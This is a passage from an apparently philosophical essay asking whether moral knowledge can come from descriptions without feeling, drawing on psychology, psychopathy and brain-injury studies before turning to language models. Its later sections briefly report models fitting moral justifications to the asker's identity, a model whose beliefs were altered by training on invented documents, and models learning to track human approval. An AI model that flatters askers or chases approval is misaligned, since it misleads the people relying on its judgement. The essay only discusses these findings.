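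Researchers disagree about how much of this difference is psychological. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the data and concluded that almost all of the difference came from chance variation in small samples. They repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds. The students' estimates closely matched the outcomes they had seen, but those outcomes were a poor guide to the true odds.

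*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. On its simpler measure, choices from description and from experience differed by 9.7 percentage points on average. The difference was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain result, and nearly vanished when both options were gambles. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference. People who could stop sampling whenever they liked never saw at least one possible result in 36% of cases. But sampling error can't be the whole explanation, because a difference remained even when the frequencies people saw were very close to the true ones.

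The rest of the explanation may be that people weigh rare events differently depending on how they learned about them. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, report that in earlier analyses that took account of what each person had actually seen, people gave rare events too much weight after either kind of learning, and more so after experience. On this evidence, someone who had met one betrayal in ten dealings might take it more seriously than someone who had read "one in ten". People who learn from experience seem careless about rare events mainly because many of them haven't met one.

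Tiede and colleagues then ran two experiments in which people chose between an option they had read about and one they had tried. The difference in weighting disappeared, and people didn't favour either kind of option. Ben's real choices are often of this mixed kind. If he is choosing between confiding in the colleague he has read about and someone he has worked with for a month, he may not discount the danger from the colleague just because he read about it.

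These experiments concern how often something bad happens, and we can learn very little from them about how bad it is. Each point in Hertwig and colleagues' study was worth two cents, so the worst loss was 64 cents. Betrayals of confidence also aren't random, unlike the payouts from a button. If the colleague talks only when he has an audience, the seven secrets he kept over coffee are little evidence of what he'll do in a meeting. Ben could learn this from Ana's pages but not from his own quiet conversations with the colleague.

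However, nobody can write "one in ten" until somebody has counted the cases. Ana was betrayed once, so she can't honestly give Ben a rate. Parents who read about a childhood vaccine can learn that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after it, as Hertwig and colleagues mention, because other people have pooled the records of a great many children. Few doctors have seen such a case. A description can teach more than one person's experience when it draws on the experience of many people, but Ana's two pages draw only on her own.

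### Judging a hardship while feeling a little of it

It can be harder to learn from words how serious a harm is than how often it happens. Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and George Loewenstein studied this in *What Constitutes Torture?* (2011). Legal definitions of torture usually depend on how severe the pain is, and the people who judge that are rarely in pain themselves. In four experiments, people feeling a mild form of the pain that an interrogation method causes were more likely than others to call the method torture or unethical. A shivering judge, for instance, would be more likely to count a freezing cell as torture.

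The fourth experiment suggested that people in comfort underestimate the harm, rather than that people in pain exaggerate it. All the participants could know what the interrogators did, but those who had felt a little of it judged it more severely. This is the best experimental evidence so far that feeling can contribute to the weight people give a harm, the third of the five things Ana might pass on.

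Unlike the comparisons about shocks and buttons, this one concerns hardships that nearly every adult has felt at some time: being cold, exhausted or left out. If people in comfort still underestimate these hardships, then having once felt them isn't enough to correct the judgement, and people need to be feeling something like them now. That is awkward for those who favour experience over description. It also means Ana may lose part of what she learned. A year later, rested and popular, she might read her own pages, wonder why she made so much of it, and be no better placed than Ben to say how bad it was.

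The finding also suggests that Ana could help by adding one sentence: "When you're comfortable, you'll think this was milder than it was." Ben could then raise his estimate without feeling any worse, just as a driver who knows his speedometer reads low can allow for it. He wouldn't know exactly how much to add, but neither would a judge with cold hands, because the judge's discomfort is much milder than the prisoner's.

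Whether a painful act is torture depends on who is doing it and why, as well as on how much it hurts. A dentist can hurt a patient badly without torturing anyone. A person in pain may focus so closely on the suffering that they give these other questions less thought. The experiments show that current pain changes the verdict and that people in comfort misjudge the pain, but it would take a further argument to show that people in pain reach better verdicts overall.

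### What every participant could already feel

All these experiments change how people learn something while leaving their capacity to feel unchanged. Raes and colleagues' study is the clearest example. Before they explained the patterns, they gave every student a shock to the leg, at a strength they had set for that student. When they later said that a pattern would bring a shock, each student knew what the word meant. The pattern with the lightning bolt had never hurt anyone, but the students could fear it by thinking of a pain they had felt minutes before.

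People who were given no sample shock would still have burned a finger or stubbed a toe, so a warning can frighten them by evoking a feeling they already know how to have. This is encouraging for Ben, but it gives no reason to think that Ana's pages would cause unease in a reader who had never felt anything.

Such a reader would fail some of the tests. Without feelings, it couldn't truthfully report fear, and without a body it couldn't sweat. Other tests don't seem to require feeling. A simple computer program could store the sentence "This pattern means a shock", predict the shock and choose the action that prevents it. The arithmetic of the seven dealings is the same for any learner, and a learner that accepted "one in ten" on trust would have the right rate whether or not a betrayal had ever upset it.

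Feeling may still have made a difference to the people who passed these tests. People who had only had instructions avoided the shock as reliably as people who had felt it, but they may have done so because the instructions frightened them. If so, their success shows that words can produce fear and that fear can produce caution, but not whether the instructions would have worked without the fear. The trust game is ambiguous in the same way, since players may have risked their money on the good partner because they liked him.

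Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving the instruction to people who understand it but don't become afraid. Some people with certain kinds of brain damage come close to this, and a few people are born unable to feel pain. Someone like that might expect the shock as confidently as the students in Ghent did, yet see no reason to move their leg.

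## People who have the descriptions but lack the feeling

One woman has never felt touch, warmth, cold or pain anywhere on the surface of her body. *Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development* (Mason, Reder and colleagues, 2024) reports that she has above-average intelligence, recognises emotions in herself and others, and gets on normally with people. She is also anxious, largely about dangers her condition makes real. Mason, Reder and colleagues think the anxiety is useful because it keeps her alert. If someone told her that her leg was against a hot radiator, she would presumably move it. But her caution may depend on the anxiety, so her case doesn't show that a warning would work on someone who felt nothing at all.

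She must have learned most of what she knows about burns and cuts from other people. Some people with psychopathy or brain damage may have had to learn about guilt or sympathy in a similar way, and people born blind have to learn about colour like this. They are the nearest thing to a reader who has Ana's pages and lacks the feeling. Such a reader could succeed or fail at three different things:

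1. Correct verdicts: saying that an act is wrong, or that an injury hurts, when it is so.
2. Correct weighing: judging how bad it is compared with other things.
3. Right conduct: acting accordingly.

There is no agreed list of true moral judgements, so researchers usually count an answer as normal if it matches what most other people say.

### Rating pains they have never had

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) studied twelve patients who had been unable to feel pain since birth. The patients didn't wince at or pull away from long pinpricks, hard pinches, or contact with things at 0°C and 50°C, according to the blogger Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006).

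The patients first read about imaginary situations, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite, and rated the pain from 1 to 10. Their ratings of how much these things would hurt other people did not differ from a comparison group's. They were also about as likely as that group to see pain in people's faces.

Then they watched video clips of accidents, including a gymnast falling from a bar and a woman falling on a treadmill. The clips didn't show the victims' faces or include their cries. This time the patients' ratings were lower than the comparison group's and varied more, and the patients found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

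So the patients could judge pain correctly when someone had described the injury to them. People often talk about having a tooth drilled, and anyone who listens can learn that it hurts far more than a mosquito bite. But nobody had told the patients how much the fall on the treadmill hurt, so they had to work it out from what they saw, and they tended to underestimate it. Ben might have the same trouble if he watched the recording of the meeting without having read Ana's account.

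Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions also gave higher pain ratings, both for faces and for accidents. The comparison group showed no such link. The patients may therefore have used their empathy to make up for not feeling pain themselves.

Danziger and other colleagues scanned patients' brains in a 2009 study. According to *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, scenes of other people in pain activated the patients' insula and cingulate cortex, two regions that are also active when people feel pain. The British Psychological Society reports that the more empathic patients had more activity in regions that help people take another person's point of view. This fits the idea that they imagined the victim's distress but could not imagine the sensation.

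People born unable to feel physical pain still know distress from their own experience. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people with one genetic form of the condition. They have a full range of emotions, including painful ones, and can tell that spicy food is "hot", but they can't tell when food is hot enough to burn them, which puts them at risk of injury. They surely know that scalding food burns people, but they don't feel it burning their own mouths.

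### Colour without sight

People born blind have something like Mary's problem, but they know a surprising amount about how things look. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people (20 and 35) to sort and rank animals by their appearance. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about size, height, shape and skin texture. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* mentions that blind and sighted participants both thought elephants and rhinos were bigger than bears and cows, but only the sighted thought bears were bigger than cows.

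The blind participants in this study seemed to have worked out what animals look like, apart from their colour, from what kind of animal each one was and where it lived. They would reason, for example, that a bat has a mammal's fur and a bird's shape. If they had instead relied on remembering what sighted people told them, such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best with whatever sighted people find easiest to describe. That was colour, and colour was what the blind and sighted participants disagreed about most.

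*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Bedny and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But they were just as good at reasoning about why things have the colours they do. They expected two bananas or two stop signs to share a colour, but not two cars. They made similar inferences about invented objects, which nobody could have described to them.

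This suggests that people can form a general understanding from words and apply it to new cases, even when they have missed some of the simple facts. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about harm from Ana's pages.

Other evidence shows how much language can teach. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults give almost identical answers when asked how similar visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind people often learn consistent associations with colours from language. Blind people may even understand complicated sentences better than sighted people do. One explanation in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* is that they have to rely on the words alone, while sighted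 listeners can often look for other clues.

However, someone can know a fact about colour without using it. In an earlier study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but they didn't take colour into account when sorting the foods into groups. Similarly, Ben could remember exactly what the colleague did but not consider it when deciding whom to have lunch with.

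These studies also do not show that anyone can learn from words what red looks like. Nobody disputes that blind people can learn truths about colour, and Jackson was asking what those truths leave out. Moral knowledge may also include something that people can't learn from description, but they could still judge most harms correctly without it.

### Rules of morality and rules of etiquette

Psychopathy should be a more direct test, because the missing feelings are supposed to be moral ones. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, list superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt among the features of psychopathy. Researchers who work with prisoners usually measure it with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which an assessor scores from 0 to 40. Most of them count a person as psychopathic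 above 25 or 30.

In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995), James Blair tested whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventional ones. Wearing pyjamas to a restaurant breaks a convention and would be fine if the restaurant allowed it, whereas hitting the waiter would be wrong even with the restaurant's permission. Children usually see this difference by about the age of three.

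Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten non-psychopathic offenders. The psychopaths distinguished much less between the two kinds of rule, and when they explained why an act was wrong, they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare. Blair thought that people normally learn the distinction by being upset at other people's distress. Someone who isn't upset by it would have no reason to treat hitting a waiter as a different kind of offence from wearing pyjamas.

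The psychopaths in Blair's study treated breaches of etiquette as moral wrongs, rather than treating hitting people as a mere breach of etiquette. Blair suggested that they were trying to convince the staff that they had reformed. If so, their answers may reflect that aim more than what they knew about morality.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, designed a version of the task in which offenders would gain nothing by calling every act wrong. They told 109 offenders that exactly half the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asked them to pick them out. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the offenders did.

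Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, thinks this is weaker evidence of moral knowledge than it looks. Telling people that half the acts belong in each group makes the task easier. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in people's answers, and Levy points out that an intelligent person can pick up patterns in how others use words like "wrong". People's total scores on the checklist made no difference, but those who scored high on the part about emotion did worse. Levy suggests they managed while they could rely on such clues, and went wrong when they had to use their own judgement.

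Levy means this as a criticism, but the result also bears on what words can teach. Someone who learned to tell moral wrongs from other breaches by noticing how people talk has learned the distinction from description. The less emotional offenders did worse, which suggests that they hadn't learned all of it.

### Pushing a man off a bridge

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser used harder questions in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. The harm was impersonal in seven of the dilemmas, as when someone flips a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. It was personal in the other 14, as when someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

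All three groups approved of the impersonal harms more often than the personal ones, and the groups did not differ significantly. The psychopathic offenders also thought keeping promises and not stealing were about as important as the others did. In a separate test, however, a stress hormone rose significantly under pressure in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand the difference between right and wrong but don't care about it.

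With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a difference. In eight of the eleven dilemmas about harming one person to help others, the psychopaths approved of the harm more often than the other groups, and in four of those the difference was 20 to 40 percentage points.

Larger collections of data suggest a small difference. Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found that psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning, which would explain about 2.6% and 1% of the variation. It isn't clear that the unusual choices are mistakes, because they counted it as unusual to sacrifice one person to save more, which a utilitarian would often recommend.

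Psychopathy may affect how people weigh moral considerations more than it affects their verdicts. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) asked 20 psychopathic offenders and 25 others about cases in which someone harmed another person deliberately, tried to but failed, or caused harm by accident. The psychopaths' answers differed from the others' only for accidents, which they considered more acceptable. An accident involves no bad intention, so it seems bad mainly because the victim suffers, and the psychopaths seemed to give that suffering less weight.

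*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports similar findings from three studies. How much psychopathy affects a judgement may depend on whether the person has to consider the victim's distress, especially fear.

Cima and colleagues suggest explaining such results by separating two processes. Emotion may affect how severely people judge an act, while some other process determines whether they judge it wrong at all. Someone with weaker emotions would then agree that humiliating Ana was wrong but rank it closer to a minor rudeness. This also fits the pain-insensitive patients, who could see from the videos that people had been hurt but underestimated their pain.

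Psychopathic people may also know fairly well what others accept but differ in what they accept themselves. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some participants whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The answers suggested that people who score high on psychopathy have different standards of their own and also understand society's standards somewhat differently.

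### Whether psychopaths lack the feeling

All this assumes that psychopaths feel less for other people, which is now in doubt. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues, which covered 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people assessed with the Hare checklists. Of the studies' 1,672 results, 1,490 (89%) showed no significant connection between psychopathy and empathy. Studies with more statistical power found even fewer connections.

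Chance alone should make about 5% of results significant, so the remaining 11% might include some small real differences. Larsen and colleagues think it more likely that researchers tried several analyses and kept those that gave significant results. Many of the tests also asked people only to recognise an emotion in a face, which someone might do without sharing it. The review covers empathy but not guilt, which Kauppinen's prediction about psychopaths depends on.

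Evidence from brain scans doesn't settle the matter. Larsen reports in the Nautilus article *What We Still Get Wrong About Psychopaths* that 64% of 791 results from structural scans showed nothing significant. Scientists who reviewed the field left out most of these null results, which on average made up only about 9% of the results they reported.

If psychopaths feel roughly as much as other people, their normal moral judgments don't show that someone could learn right from wrong without feeling. The offenders in Cima and colleagues' study are slightly better evidence, because their measured response to stress was weak. But someone can respond weakly to stress and still feel sorry for others.

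### Knowing on paper

Many psychopaths behave worse than their answers to moral questions suggest. One explanation is that judging an act is different from choosing it. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that people with more psychopathic traits differed from others in what they said they would do, but not in what they said was acceptable. This doesn't agree well with the results of Cima and colleagues, who also asked "Would you do it?" and found that psychopaths answered normally. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) found no meaningful connection between offenders' total psychopathy scores and their moral decisions, but particular aspects of psychopathy were associated with opposite tendencies that could cancel out in the total.

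Bad conduct may also have little to do with a lack of moral feeling. *Executive functions in psychopathy*, a meta-analysis, found that psychopathic people are slightly worse at planning and at stopping themselves. These weaknesses were associated with an impulsive, antisocial way of life, but not with the emotional side of psychopathy. A man may hit someone because he acts too quickly, even though he knows he shouldn't and would feel bad about it.

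A patient known as EVR is a clear example of someone who knew the right answers but couldn't live by them. Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described him in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient with acquired sociopathy* (1991). He was a successful accountant until the age of 35, when surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead that is involved in emotion and decision-making. His intelligence stayed well above average, but he lost his job, went bankrupt after a reckless business venture and divorced twice.

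Saver and Damasio asked a man with brain damage to suggest ways to handle awkward social situations, foresee the consequences of an action, plan how to reach a social goal, predict how a story would end, and discuss moral dilemmas. He did at least as well as people without brain damage. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient called Elliot, apparently the same man, who thought of plenty of sensible things to do in one situation and then said he still wouldn't know which to choose.

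Damasio's explanation is that feelings left over from past successes and failures normally make some options seem attractive and others alarming before a person has thought them through. EVR could still list the options, but none of them stood out. (Researchers have found comparable gaps between the moral judgements language models state and what they do.)

Other people with this kind of injury follow the same pattern. According to *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, adults who suffer it usually score normally on tests of language, memory and intelligence, but become self-centred, make poor decisions and show little empathy. Cima and colleagues report that they are also more willing than other people to approve of personally killing one person to save several, though they agree with others about most dilemmas.

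EVR's case shows that a person can keep social and moral knowledge after the feelings that go with it have weakened, but not that anyone could acquire it without them. He had 35 years before his operation to feel embarrassed, guilty and sorry for people, and to learn from those feelings. He is therefore more like Johnston's lecturer than like a reader who has only ever read descriptions of such feelings.

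### Injuries in the first years of life

People whose prefrontal cortex is damaged in early childhood have to do most of their moral learning afterwards. Steven Anderson and colleagues studied two such people in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (1999). Both had suffered the damage before they were sixteen months old, and they were 20 and 23 at the time of the study. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* reports that they lacked empathy and behaved amorally.

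Both had normal intelligence and had grown up in stable homes with parents who tried to teach them how to behave. But even when they only had to discuss moral dilemmas, they reasoned like young children and thought mainly about how to avoid punishment. They seemed never to have gained much of the knowledge of right and wrong that EVR had kept.

Two people aren't many, but later work supports the contrast. In *Arrested development* (2014), Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared patients who suffered the damage while growing up with patients who suffered it as adults. The first group was more willing than other people to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting someone for their own benefit. The second group rejected such acts as firmly as anyone else. Taber-Thomas and colleagues also found this greater willingness in people with psychopathy, contrary to what Cima and colleagues had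 reported.

*Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* traces such cases back to 1948, when Spafford Ackerly and Arthur Benton described a patient with very early prefrontal damage as having a "primary social defect". The trouble may not become obvious until years later, when the child faces greater demands. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites studies suggesting that earlier damage to this region does less harm to general thinking and more to moral reasoning than later damage does.

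These patients are the closest known cases to a learner who never had the feelings. They heard what other children hear about kindness and fairness and were intelligent enough to understand it, but they still didn't learn the moral verdicts. At first sight, this counts strongly against the idea that descriptions are enough.

But people born blind never had the experience either, and they learn about colour quite well. One possible reason for the difference is that a blind child can be as eager as any other to learn what colour things are, and as sorry to get it wrong. A child who doesn't mind being scolded and isn't pleased by praise has much less reason to listen. Anderson and colleagues found that their two patients barely reacted to signs of coming punishment and took little account of later consequences, even in a card game for money. So the patients may have failed to learn about right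 and wrong because correction of any kind had little effect on them.

If that is so, children learn moral truths through feeling, but feeling doesn't have to be part of what they learn. A learner that responded to correction in some other way might learn the same truths without it. We can't tell from the two patients whether this is possible, because their injuries damaged both their moral feelings and their ability to learn from mistakes. They also still had some feelings, since people with this kind of damage can lose their tempers.

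### New situations

Kauppinen predicted that people who can't feel guilt would have difficulty in new situations. For situations described on paper, the evidence is mostly against him. In one dilemma from Cima and colleagues' study, participants had to judge whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers wouldn't find everyone in a bunker. Few of the offenders can have thought about that before, yet they answered much as other people did. They can't have been applying a memorised rule such as "never kill", because in the trolley dilemmas they approved of flipping the switch more often than of pushing the man. Blind people, who certainly lack a phenomenal grasp of colour, can also reason about the colours of objects they have never heard of.

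Kauppinen could reply that the offenders weren't really without guilt, and Larsen's review makes this more plausible. But that reply would leave his prediction untested. He might instead point to the patients with early brain damage, who struggled with dilemmas. However, they are weak support for his view because they had trouble learning from experience in general.

The prediction seems better supported for situations that nobody has put into words. The pain-insensitive patients estimated pain much as other people did when they read about an injury, but underestimated it when they had only a video without faces or cries. EVR could handle difficult situations in a story but not in his own life. In a written dilemma, as in Ana's test cases, someone has already picked out what matters.

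Researchers could test this for moral feeling using videos, as Danziger did. They could film a meeting in which someone offers mocking congratulations, as in Ana's third test case. They could show it to people who feel little or no guilt, and to others of similar intelligence and self-control, and ask whether anything in the meeting bothered them. Later, they could give both groups a written description of the same remark. If the people who feel little or no guilt missed the insult in the film but recognised it in writing, Kauppinen would be right about new situations. A better description would not have helped them in the meeting, because nobody there would have described the remark for them.

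## Whether training on text is a way of learning from testimony

A text-trained model is almost the opposite of the two people injured in infancy. They barely responded to correction, whereas its training consists almost entirely of correction, and it may never have felt anything. Whether it feels is disputed. Poole (2026), in *An AI cannot ‘know’ in every sense*, reports that the AI company Anthropic found "emotion-related representations" shaping the behaviour of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left open whether the model feels anything. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, argues that a model's trained denials of feeling are no better as evidence than trained affirmations would be.

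Suppose that it feels nothing. There is still an argument that it could know much of what feelings have taught other people:

1. People's feelings detect harm and betrayal.
2. People's writing records what their feelings detected.
3. A learner can extract this record from the writing.
4. Knowing what a feeling detected doesn't require having the feeling.

Historians learn how cold a winter was in much the same way, by reading other people's thermometer records. They don't need to have taken the readings or felt the cold themselves. But each premise is open to doubt.

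### What the feelings detected

The first premise requires only that feelings are right more often than chance. Even Brady, who denies that emotions are evidence, could accept this, because feelings that were right no more often than chance would be useless even as alarms. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* (2025) contrasts sentimentalists, who think people need affect to learn moral truths about particular situations, with rationalists, who think moral knowledge starts from principles. A rationalist may doubt that we detect much through feelings. But people write down their principles too, so if the rationalist is right, a learner without feelings misses less.

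Pooling many people's reactions can produce a reliable judgment even when each reaction is unreliable. Suppose 101 people each write about whether a certain joke was cruel, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, so a learner who had all 101 accounts could judge the joke better than nearly everyone who wrote them.

Pooling opinions can also mislead the learner. If all 101 people took their opinion from one newspaper column, their agreement is no better evidence than the column itself. If people's feelings mislead them about some kind of act, so that each has only a 40% chance of being right, the same arithmetic makes the majority right about 2% of the time. Someone who pooled the reactions to same-sex couples in a century of newspapers would have become very confident of a wrong conclusion.

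Models seem to pick up reactions of this doubtful kind. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* gave three OpenAI models stories about acts that break a taboo but harm nobody. The models condemned these acts a little less than people do, and their verdicts followed how much an act would bother someone, not how much harm it did. Anyone who thinks harmless acts can't be wrong will conclude that the models learned people's mistaken reactions along with their sound ones, though someone who thinks such acts can be wrong may see no mistake here.

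### What people write down

The second premise is true of much writing, including writing that never mentions a feeling. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that emotion influences the judgements of people who argue about morality in news and online forums, and that their text reflects this. Ana's account would still show her humiliation if she deleted the word, because she mentions the imitated voice that hurt her and leaves out details that didn't, such as the colour of the carpet.

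However, people write about some harms much more than others. Imagine 1,000 betrayals, 100 of them public and 900 private. If the victims write about half of the public ones and one in a hundred of the private ones, a learner gets 50 accounts of public betrayal and nine of private betrayal. Judging from these accounts, about 85% of betrayals would seem to be public, when the true figure is 10%. Ten times as much text with the same bias wouldn't correct that estimate.

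It also matters who does the writing. A family in a large house may leave letters complaining that the maid is slow, while the maid, who can't write or has no time to, leaves no record of how they speak to her or of her fear of them.

A learner can correct for some of this. Surveys, court records and anonymous confessions include things that people leave out of letters, and a learner that knew how rarely people write about private betrayals could adjust its estimate of how common they are. Personal experience is also a skewed sample. But this kind of adjustment only changes the weight of existing accounts, so it can't recover what the maid noticed if nobody wrote it down.

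### Extracting the record

Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) how language models are trained. Given a stretch of text, a network assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical settings so that it assigns the actual continuation a higher probability, and repeats this, often over trillions of words. In a second stage, developers train the network further on example conversations and on people's rankings of its answers.

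Training such a system to predict words doesn't show that it knows only which words tend to follow which. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the task that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Anything that has to predict how Ana's story continues would do better if it kept track of who had promised what to whom.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, discusses the clearest demonstration that text can yield more than word patterns. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the network's predicted moves changed. But as Reynolds points out, the list of moves completely determines the position of the pieces. A written account of an exchange between two people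 doesn't completely determine what happened, since the writer may have left out the look that made the exchange cruel.

Some evidence suggests that models also extract moral distinctions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that models represent categories such as harm, cheating and betrayal separately but in related ways, and that this structure reflects the statistics of the text. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues more generally that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. That would describe Ana's grasp of the pattern in betrayals, which she can follow but can't state.

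One difficulty is that a model may extract too many records. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one of their own. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions earlier work on "moral mimicry", in which a model fits its justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. If a model tells Ana that the colleague betrayed her and tells the colleague that Ana is oversensitive, it has evidently learned how both sides talk. It is harder to say that it believes either side, and most philosophers think that knowledge requires belief.

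The other difficulty is that the text mixes honest reports with fiction, mistakes and lies, and a model can readily absorb an invention. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, a LessWrong post, describes training an open model on 6,903 invented documents that presupposed a made-up fact. Afterwards, the model seemed to believe it "quite deeply".

Those documents all supported one another, which real lies seldom do. In an ordinary collection of text, honest accounts contradict false ones, and a system that predicts text does so better if it can tell a novel from a court report, because the two continue differently. A story about an invented betrayal can also be accurate about what betrayal does to people, so fiction isn't necessarily a contaminant.

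Reynolds proposes a condition for distinguishing the good cases from the bad. When people correct their statements against the facts, the corrections leave traces in their writing, and a model trained on that writing can inherit the benefit. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. Propaganda can leave equally persistent traces, but its authors revised it to please an audience or a party, so a model trained on it inherits a practice of persuading people.

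The condition would favour moral writing from records in which victims could reply. A man who calls his jokes harmless may change his mind when the person he mocked replies that she dreaded coming to work. If editors never print her reply, his view goes uncorrected, however many people repeat it. But the condition is harder to check for morality than for chemistry, because deciding which changes of opinion were corrections takes moral judgement.

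### Whether anyone is telling the model anything

Most recent philosophical work on language models and testimony asks whether people can receive testimony from a model. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that the language conversational AIs produce challenges theories that assume human speakers. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that asserting something is an action for which the speaker must be answerable, so a machine that can't be responsible for its actions can't testify. They argue that evaluating reasons also requires being answerable, which suggests that a model couldn't fully be a recipient of testimony either.

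Reynolds considers the model as a receiver of testimony and concludes that it inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". It didn't take part in the conversations in its training text, and it didn't trust any of the speakers. Whether this rules out learning from testimony depends on what makes testimony a source of knowledge, and philosophers have at least three accounts of that.

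According to assurance theories, Ana gives Ben her word and so takes responsibility for the truth of what she tells him. That gives him a reason to believe her beyond her track record, and a right to complain if she misled him. A flatmate who reads the pages over Ben's shoulder has no such right, because Ana promised her nothing. A text-trained model is in the flatmate's position for almost everything people have written, so on this account its training isn't testimony.

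A second account, based on reliable transmission, holds that learning from testimony can require only that the speaker is reliable and that the hearer's way of accepting what people say preserves that reliability. Training might meet this standard for some simple truths. Thousands of people have written that being laughed at hurts, they wrote it because it is true, and a model trained on their writing ends up treating it as true. But a model may also learn things nobody ever said, such as which combinations of tone, audience and history turn a joke into an insult. It can't have learned these through transmission, because no speaker had that knowledge to pass on.

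On the third account, people's words are simply evidence, like footprints, and a hearer infers from them what is probably true. This account seems to describe training most closely, although a model doesn't reason that "Ana wrote this, people like Ana are usually right, so he probably betrayed her". The gradual adjustment of the network's settings to fit what many people wrote is the only part of training that might resemble an inference.

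An evidential account has to explain what entitles the learner to treat the text as good evidence. Reductionists require a reason to trust speakers that doesn't itself come from testimony, and a model with only text has no such reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting circle, in which you check Alice's word against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's, then have to go back to Alice to check Carly's. It also retells Jennifer Lackey's case in which you see aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, that says tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no particular reason to doubt the notebook, but believing it still seems irrational.

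A model has the advantage of learning from a large number of written accounts, many by writers who never met but still agree. It is unlikely that they all invented the same pains. Still, a reductionist could reply that judging this unlikely requires already knowing a little about how people come to write things.

Requiring positive reasons to trust a speaker would imply that three-year-olds, who haven't checked their parents' reliability, don't learn from what their parents tell them. Nearly everyone thinks they do, so some philosophers require positive reasons only of adults. If McGrath is right that children can inherit moral knowledge from their parents in this way, showing that a model can't would take a further argument.

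The second stage of training is more like a childhood, because people interact with the model directly. Someone who ranks one answer above another gives a verdict without reasons, which is close to the kind of testimony that worries pessimists. But Reynolds warns that a model trained on people's approval may learn to track approval. A child can make the same mistake if all she learns about hitting is that it gets her mother's attention.

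People gain knowledge from words on any of these accounts, so the label "testimony" matters less than it may seem. *Assertion, Testimony, And The Epistemic Significance of Speech* describes a speaker with such high standards that she offers as speculation what other people would assert. A hearer who knows how often her speculations turn out true can learn from them, although she never vouches for any. Similarly, if Ana had written her two pages in a diary and Ben had found it, she would not have testified to him in the assurance theorist's sense. He would have had no right to complain about mistakes, but he would have learned just as much about the colleague.

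### Borrowed words

The historian in the thermometer comparison knows what "cold" means. But a learner that had never felt anything might produce the sentence "He humiliated her" whenever it was appropriate without having the concept of humiliation.

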